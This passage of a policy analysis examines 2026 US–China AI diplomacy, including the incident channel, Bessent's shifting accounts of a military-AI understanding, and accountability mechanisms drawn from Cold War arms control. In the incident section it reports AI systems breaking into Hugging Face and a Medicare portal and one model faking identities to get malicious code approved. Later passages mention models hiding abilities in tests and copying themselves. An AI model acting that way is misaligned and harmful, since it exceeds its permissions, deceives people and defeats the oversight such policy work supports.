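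Berkowitz reported that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". So either Chinese officials ignored a term Xi had accepted, or the White House overstated what he had said.

The difference is harmless for now, because Trump uses his term for all AI. But many researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any human. A later American official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model could claim it was not an "SI incident".

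Both governments called the November session the "next exchange", so they seem to have counted the New York discussion as the first. Neither text named the office that would run the dialogue or answer a call on the incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the one-page Chinese statement as "light on details". It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

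### What counts as an incident

Bessent's September proposal covered incidents related to national security. The published texts cover AI incidents without qualification, and in November Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents. These descriptions imply different thresholds, and neither government has published a definition.

Three cases from the summer of 2026 show why the channel's scope matters. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI agent entered the Australian Medicare portal. An Anthropic model created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. None of these was publicly reported to have harmed China. Washington could reasonably have told Beijing about none of them if the channel covered only incidents involving Chinese or American national security, but if it covered all AI incidents, Beijing could have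 complained that it should have heard about all three.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua. Separate lines make sense because a civilian agency would deal with a company's AI agent that broke into a server, while military commanders would deal with an armed drone that hit a ship. But some accidents would concern both, such as an AI system disabling a port that a navy also used. The published texts contain no rule for which line the duty officer should use in such a case.

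Amodei had suggested a different order to the UN Security Council that week. He wanted governments to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify them, and only then build a global alert system. The US and China chose to begin with the alerts. This was politically easier because neither government had to limit its companies or admit inspectors. But when the first warning arrives, the government receiving it will have little experience of checking the other's claims about AI.

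On 10 November, according to The Straits Times, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, not something they had used.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In late October, less than four weeks before the presidents were due to meet, officials were still discussing whether AI cooperation could be one of the results of the summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies could rent in data centres abroad.

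Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that they had agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Xinhua's Russian-language report says Xi called for more contact and coordination on AI, preventing its risks, and keeping it under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

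The next day Bessent told CNBC about the understanding on military AI, and in Reuters's report of the interview he described it in three different ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

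These are different rules. Some ships carry defences that can shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly. The first version seems to prohibit these defences, while the third probably does not. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who studies each target or one who switches a system on and leaves.

Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but it does not mention the military, and Xi had used much the same words in September. Bessent may have been describing a specific promise that Xi made in private, or he may have read one into a general remark. The 2024 nuclear statement was narrower, but the White House put it in writing.

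It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue held its promised November session. China's commerce ministry did announce that the new Board of Trade, which handles tariff cuts, had met by video on 13 November. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the AI dialogue, so the governments may have counted that meeting as the session. If so, the technical exchange he had promised on how to test models before release was part of an hour-long meeting that also covered farm exports, Iran and Taiwan. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

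### Competing ideas of what the talks are for

MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange between technical experts from government agencies, with no bargaining. The experts would compare ways of testing for a few specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that damage vital infrastructure. They would not discuss export controls, Chinese access to American models, or pressure on China to restrict its open-source models. The two sides might discuss limits on releasing models later, once they trusted each other more.

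MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action, in which each country takes the precautions it thinks worthwhile whatever the other does, from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The R Street Institute, another American think tank, recommends that the United States hold talks but sign no agreements.

Paul Triolo hopes for more, though he doesn't expect arms control. He thinks the governments could create a "crisis management mechanism" and agree on red lines for subjects such as AI-enabled hacking, military escalation and stolen models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander rejected both goals in July as too ambitious for the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed to the incident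 channel, which is part of what Triolo wanted, but they set no red lines.

A simple calculation shows when parallel action would be enough. Suppose that delaying a new model for three months of tests saves a country 4 in avoided accidents and costs it 2 in lost sales. If only one country delays, the other also gains an advantage worth L at its expense. (The numbers are invented.)

If both countries delay, each gains 2, and if neither does, each gains nothing. When L is 1, a country does better by delaying whatever its rival does, because it gains 2 rather than 1 if the rival delays and 1 rather than nothing if the rival doesn't. Both will therefore delay without an agreement, as Sheehan's approach assumes. When L is 3, a country does better by releasing early, because it gains 3 rather than 2 if the rival delays and avoids a loss of 1 if the rival doesn't. Neither will delay, although both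 would be better off if both did, so they would need an agreement that each could check.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a short lead is worth. Better tests and repairs to shared software probably belong to the first case, because a country benefits from them even if its rival does nothing. A long pause in developing frontier models looks more like the second case. Trump's remark on Fox News about competition suggests he puts most guardrails in the second case too.

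The modest approach also has a weakness, because it excludes the subject Chinese officials cared about most in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that both countries face the same technical dangers and so have enough reason to take part. That may persuade Chinese engineers, but the officials who decide whether to send them may still ask what China gets in return. Singer would refuse to trade chips for safety promises, and McGuire also wants to keep export controls out of the talks. One practical reason is that a government could hardly take back delivered chips if the other side broke a promise that nobody could check.

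### Chinese views of American motives

AI Safety China collected and translated essays that Chinese experts published around the May summit. In one, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said she would welcome exchanges on incident reports, testing methods and red teams if both sides contributed. But she said China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warned against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

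MacCarthy and Schonander would also accept much of Cai's list of topics. Cai objects to American control over how risks are defined. If American experts wrote the test for a dangerous model, they could design it so that Chinese open-source models fail and American closed models pass. A test designed by both sides would answer this objection better than an assurance of good intentions.

Xiao Qian, who helps lead the Tsinghua centre that holds the dialogue with Brookings, called a "sweeping cooperation framework" with the United States "unrealistic" and proposed narrower work on shared risks. She warned that one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as an example of how quickly the risks were growing, and argued that a loss of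 control could spread to nuclear, biological and financial systems. These experts do not treat AI safety merely as an American trick, but they don't speak for their government, and a newsletter about AI safety is likely to select people who take the subject seriously.

Official Chinese statements put more weight on growth. Guo spoke of promoting both the "development and governance" of AI, and Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported a similar message after the September summit. In July, China had launched an international AI organisation with 29 member countries, which it presented as a way to share the technology. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

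Both sides have this suspicion. In September Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, while Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China. The Chinese were probably imagining a slowdown that both countries observed, which would tend to preserve the American lead, while Trump was probably imagining one that only American companies observed, which would help China catch up.

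Beijing has some evidence for its view. McGuire, for example, wants both safety agreements that would constrain Chinese development and tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. In the interview where he reported the understanding on military AI, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both men may sincerely believe that an American lead makes the world safer. A Chinese official could accept their sincerity and still conclude that the policy was meant to hold China back.

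### Secrecy, preparation and conflicting aims

The US and China disagree over chips because their aims conflict. Each government knows what the other wants, so publishing more about their meetings would not change the dispute.

Poor preparation better explains the missing definitions. Officials could have decided during the summer what counted as an incident, who would answer messages on the channel and how soon a warning had to arrive. Instead, the governments left the subject to a trade meeting a few days before the summit. In 1958, by contrast, American and Soviet scientists had several weeks in Geneva before their governments started to negotiate a treaty.

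Privacy probably helped Bessent in New York, where he proposed the notification system in the same week that Trump was publicly rejecting controls on AI. If Bessent had first announced it as an American offer, Trump might have felt obliged to disown it. The secrecy lasted only a few days and, unlike Stassen's 1957 memorandum, left no ally or company facing an unexpected commitment.

The understanding on military AI is harder to classify because outsiders can't tell whether the presidents settled on any wording. The problem is secrecy if they agreed on a precise rule and kept the wording to themselves, and poor preparation if they never settled any. American commanders, members of Congress and allied governments have only Bessent's three versions to go by. The governments could publish one agreed sentence without revealing anything about how their weapons work.

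## Ways to put private preparation on the public record

American law probably doesn't require the Trump administration to write down what the presidents agreed in Shenzhen about military AI. But governments can prepare in private and still answer to people outside the talks. They can report the result to a legislature, ask the public what to discuss, or brief legislators and allies before an announcement. They can also publish an agreement while discussing complaints about it privately, and rely on scientific assessments that neither government wrote.

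### Reporting agreements to Congress

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, a congressional subcommittee discovered military aid and base agreements that presidents had made without telling Congress. Congress responded in 1972 with the Case-Zablocki Act, or Case Act, which required the secretary of state to send Congress every binding international agreement that had not gone to the Senate as a treaty. If publication would harm national security, the president could send the text to just two committees, which had to keep it secret, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)*.

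Presidents could avoid the act by making non-binding arrangements. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, calls Obama's nuclear deal with Iran probably the most prominent example. Amendments that took effect in September 2023 extended the act to "qualifying non-binding instruments". An arrangement qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about it. But the act exempts any non-binding arrangement made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency.

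The department that concludes an arrangement has 15 days to send the text to the State Department, which includes it in its next monthly report to congressional leaders and the two committees. The State Department has to publish the text within 120 days of the arrangement taking effect, unless the arrangement contains classified information or deals with military operations. Under the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, secret details can go into a classified annex.

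The letter provision can produce a text even when the request comes from a politician whose party controls neither the White House nor the Senate. In April 2025, the senior minority member of the Senate committee used it to request the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States. The State Department included the diplomatic notes in its May report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

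Reports often arrive late. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, found that the State Department reported 90 of 311 agreements and instruments late between October 2023 and March 2025. In one case, Congress learned of an agreement about five months after officials had concluded it. The department missed its publication deadline about half the time. In August 2026, a federal judge let the publisher of Lawfare, a website on national security law, proceed with a lawsuit over late and missing texts.

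### Would the AI agreements qualify?

The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). In their summaries, the two governments say only that they agreed to establish an incident channel, so there may not yet be a joint text to report.

If officials put an arrangement in writing, it will probably count as a qualifying instrument. The State Department's criteria include the arrangement's importance to relations with the other country and congressional or public interest in it. The department has already treated a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI as a qualifying instrument.

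The act would probably cover a channel that the Treasury or the State Department set up, but not one that rested on the Pentagon's authority, so the planned memorandum on military crisis communication would probably be exempt. A letter from a senator couldn't change that.

If the Treasury had signed a text on 25 September 2026 that took effect at once, it would have had until 10 October to send the text to the State Department. The State Department would have had to tell Congress by the end of October, before the Shenzhen summit, and the public by 23 January 2027, about two months after the summit. But an agency doesn't have to consult the State Department first on a non-binding agreement, as it does on a binding one, and it makes the initial judgement about whether the agreement is significant. Hollis, who used to work in the State Department's treaty office, lists the Treasury among the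 departments that appear to report late most often.

The understanding on military AI is even less likely to qualify. The act requires officials to put binding oral agreements in writing, but the Congressional Research Service found no explicit requirement to do so for non-binding ones. A court might conclude that Congress left it out on purpose. The administration could also argue that the understanding rests on military authority. A senator could still ask for the text, and even a reply that none existed would be useful, because it would suggest that Trump and Xi had never settled on wording.

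Even prompt reporting would only tell Congress what the administration had already done. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that "transparency is not the same as consent". Congress can require notice in advance through "report-and-wait" laws, which make the president submit a proposed arrangement and wait before starting it. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act did this, and the Congressional Research Service (2023) says that such laws are common for trade agreements. Such a delay would be excessive for a telephone line, but reasonable for a promise to restrict what American companies can release.

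### Asking the public what to discuss

Officials can also consult the public before they choose their positions. They can publish questions, collect written answers on a public docket and let people respond to one another.

The United States did this for the Board of Trade with China. In early June 2026, a few weeks after Trump's visit to Beijing, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) asked for comments on which products were not sensitive and how tariff changes would affect American workers and producers. It also asked how often the Board should meet and how the two governments should share data, according to KPMG's *USTR requests comments on scope and operation of U.S.-China Board of Trade* (2026). Comments were due by 10 July, and replies to them by 27 July.

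Kimmel proposes a similar consultation on AI. He would ask which safety efforts will be less successful without the other government's involvement, what early warning signs the latest open-weight models show, and which industry practices both governments could endorse. The first question is the most useful, because it would help officials separate work that needs China from work the United States can do alone. There was time for such a consultation, since on the Board of Trade's timetable officials would have had all the replies eight weeks before Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York.

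Chinese officials can read an American docket too. A soybean farmer who asks for lower tariffs reveals little, but an AI company that asks for urgent talks about models copying themselves may reveal that its unreleased model can do this. US officials could accept secret evidence separately, but then other experts couldn't check the most important claims. It would be better for US officials to ask publicly about kinds of risk and methods of testing rather than particular models.

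Consultation also favours organisations that have the resources to write long submissions, and officials can ignore the answers. But it gives outsiders a record they can later compare with the agenda.

### Briefing legislators and allies

Some facts are too sensitive for a public docket, but officials can show a draft in confidence to a few legislators or allied governments while there is still time to change it. The reviewers need to see the text itself, not just "outlines" like the ones Stassen gave the British in 1957.

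In the 1970s American officials kept congressional committees informed of what they had worked out with the Soviet Union about carrying out the SALT agreements. On 25 September 1979 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned two officials about Soviet compliance in a secret session, then asked the administration to declassify the transcript. Six weeks later the committee published an edited version as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), with the word "deleted" wherever officials had removed something. This let senators ask about intelligence in private and let the public read much of the exchange while the Senate was still considering the next treaty, SALT II.

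One of the witnesses, Sidney Graybeal, thought the government should consider involving Congress earlier, when officials were deciding which suspicions to raise with Moscow. Legislators would have more influence, but they would also learn secrets they couldn't discuss with voters or most of their colleagues. The administration would still choose whom to brief, and if it briefed only a few friendly senators, they couldn't consent on behalf of the rest.

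A government can persuade its allies in private without persuading its rival. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. It showed its evidence to some NATO allies, who agreed with its conclusion. But *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) reports that the United States never released the evidence to Russia or the public. American officials didn't publicly name the missile until late 2017 or describe the alleged violation until November 2018.

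Podvig and Woolf consider it virtually certain that Russia knew which missile the Americans meant. But the secrecy let Russia say it had seen no proof, and the two governments never agreed on the basic facts. The treaty ended in August 2019, though by then neither government was very committed to saving it. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry, the US might convince Britain of its explanation with a private briefing, but it would still need evidence it could show China.

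### A public agreement with a private commission

The ABM Treaty was public, but a confidential body, the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), handled questions about compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the commission in December 1972. It also dealt with the SALT limits on offensive missiles and a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war.

The governments published the Standing Consultative Commission's regulations, which have nine short paragraphs. Each government appointed a commissioner, who could bring any experts he needed. The commissioners told each other in advance, when possible, what they planned to raise, and they could exchange messages between sessions. They met in private and usually told the press little more than the time and place. Neither commissioner could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

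Graybeal, a former American commissioner, said this privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous event before outsiders declared it a violation. By 1979 the Americans had raised eight issues, including whether the Soviet Union was testing an air-defence system against missiles. Graybeal said they discussed a radar involved in that dispute without revealing intelligence sources. The Soviet side had complaints too, and he thought one of them, about shelters over American missile silos, was legitimate. He naturally wanted to defend his old commission, but the senators he was addressing could check his testimony against a top-secret account of each dispute.

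The SCC also did some work similar to what the AI incident channel now needs. The 1971 agreement required the two governments to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear dangers, and in 1975 and 1976 the commission negotiated a protocol to speed up these notifications. The protocol took effect on 30 March 1977, and the Senate committee received it five weeks later.

The SCC could not settle disputes that leaders wanted to continue. The Americans raised the Krasnoyarsk radar there in 1983. Soviet representatives eventually conceded that the radar would be poor at tracking objects in space, which undermined their claim that they had built it for that purpose. But Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it only in 1989, after American officials reportedly warned that the dispute might stop the Senate from approving a new treaty on long-range weapons. The private talks helped establish the facts,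 and Moscow's desire for a new treaty gave it a reason to act on them.

A private body can also help governments overlook a violation. In 2007 Russia tested an existing type of missile with several warheads instead of one and declared it a new type. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) required a new type to be substantially different. The treaty's commission accepted distinctive paint on the launcher and a red box on the missile's container as the difference. Podvig and Woolf see this as useful flexibility. A senator who had voted for strict limits might have disagreed, but the State Department published the commission's wording.

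Governments can also stop using such a body. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that Reagan's administration played down the SCC between 1981 and 1985, while newspaper allegations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion there harder. In 1988 American instructions called a second session that year unnecessary, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*.

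The SCC could at least check a radar's location against a treaty's text. Officials on the AI incident channel will need published rules to check incidents against, though each incident report could stay private.

### Scientific assessments that both sides can cite

If a Chinese negotiator doubts an American test result, both sides may find it easier to discuss a finding that neither government wrote. The 1946 committee of scientists on atomic energy similarly relied mostly on public information.

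The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. More than 100 experts helped with the second edition, published in February 2026, and about 30 countries and international organisations supported it. The report reviews research on what AI can do, its risks and ways to reduce them, but doesn't recommend policies. China supported the second edition, but the United States, which had backed the first, did not.

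The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed 40 members for three years, including two Americans and two Chinese, who serve as individuals. China voted for the appointments, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against them. The United States objected to the UN taking on this role. The panel deals only with non-military uses of AI, so it can't assess the understanding reached in Shenzhen.

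An American official could still cite a finding from either group without endorsing the group. But Washington's opposition makes this awkward and gives Chinese officials an easy reply if the American cites only the findings that suit him. The assessments also depend mainly on published evidence, so Beijing can learn from them how a model might hide its abilities in a test, but not whether an unreleased American model has done so. An annual report will also miss several generations of models, so it is more useful for definitions and test methods than for the latest scores.

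### How the methods compare

| Method | Confidentiality | Legitimacy | Technical credibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting to Congress | High during talks, and a classified annex can protect details afterwards | Moderate, because Congress usually learns after the decision | Low, because a text doesn't prove the technical claims behind it |
| Public comment | Low for the agenda, but officials can keep their negotiating positions secret | High if officials explain how they used the comments | Moderate, because experts can challenge one another but can't cite secret evidence |
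| Early briefings | High unless somebody leaks | Moderate, because only a few people can object | Moderate with allies who see the evidence, low with everyone else |
| Private commission | High for discussions, low for the public rules | Moderate if legislators learn the results | High between the two governments if they share data, lower with outsiders |
| Scientific assessment | Low, because it relies on published work | High among supporters, weaker in a country that rejects it | High for general findings, low for unreleased models |

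These are judgements about how each method works when officials use it properly. A late report to Congress or a briefing without the text would deserve a lower legitimacy rating.

### What China can disclose

China's revised state secrets law took effect on 1 May 2024. It lets officials classify information about diplomacy, science and technology, and major state decisions, normally for up to 10, 20 or 30 years depending on the level of secrecy. The revision also added rules for "work secrets", information that isn't a state secret but could cause harm if released. A Chinese researcher who isn't sure whether a test result falls into one of these categories has a good reason not to disclose it.

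The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratifies treaties and important agreements, but it has no opposition party whose senior member could demand the text of an informal arrangement. China does sometimes consult the public on domestic rules. In April 2023 its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI for comment, and the final version in July was less strict. Officials could similarly seek public comment on AI risks before talks with the United States, though this would be a bigger step than consulting on domestic rules.

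Graybeal told senators in 1979 that the Soviet government regarded secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving any of it up. Kimmel likewise writes that China is hesitant to offer the transparency that arms control usually needs. If Washington waited for equal openness before informing Congress, Beijing could keep American legislators uninformed by disclosing nothing. If Washington doesn't wait, Chinese officials will learn more about the American debate than Americans learn about theirs. That is a real disadvantage, but a modest one if the technical details stay in a classified annex.

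The two governments could still agree on a minimum that both will publish, much as they did in their summaries of the September 2026 summit. Any rules for the channel should also state that each government may brief its own legislature and allies without the other's permission. The SCC's regulations did not say this. When the committee's chairman, Frank Church, asked in 1979 whether the Soviet side could veto publication, Graybeal had to explain that the Americans had ruled out a veto during the negotiations, even though the paragraph in the regulations seemed to allow one.
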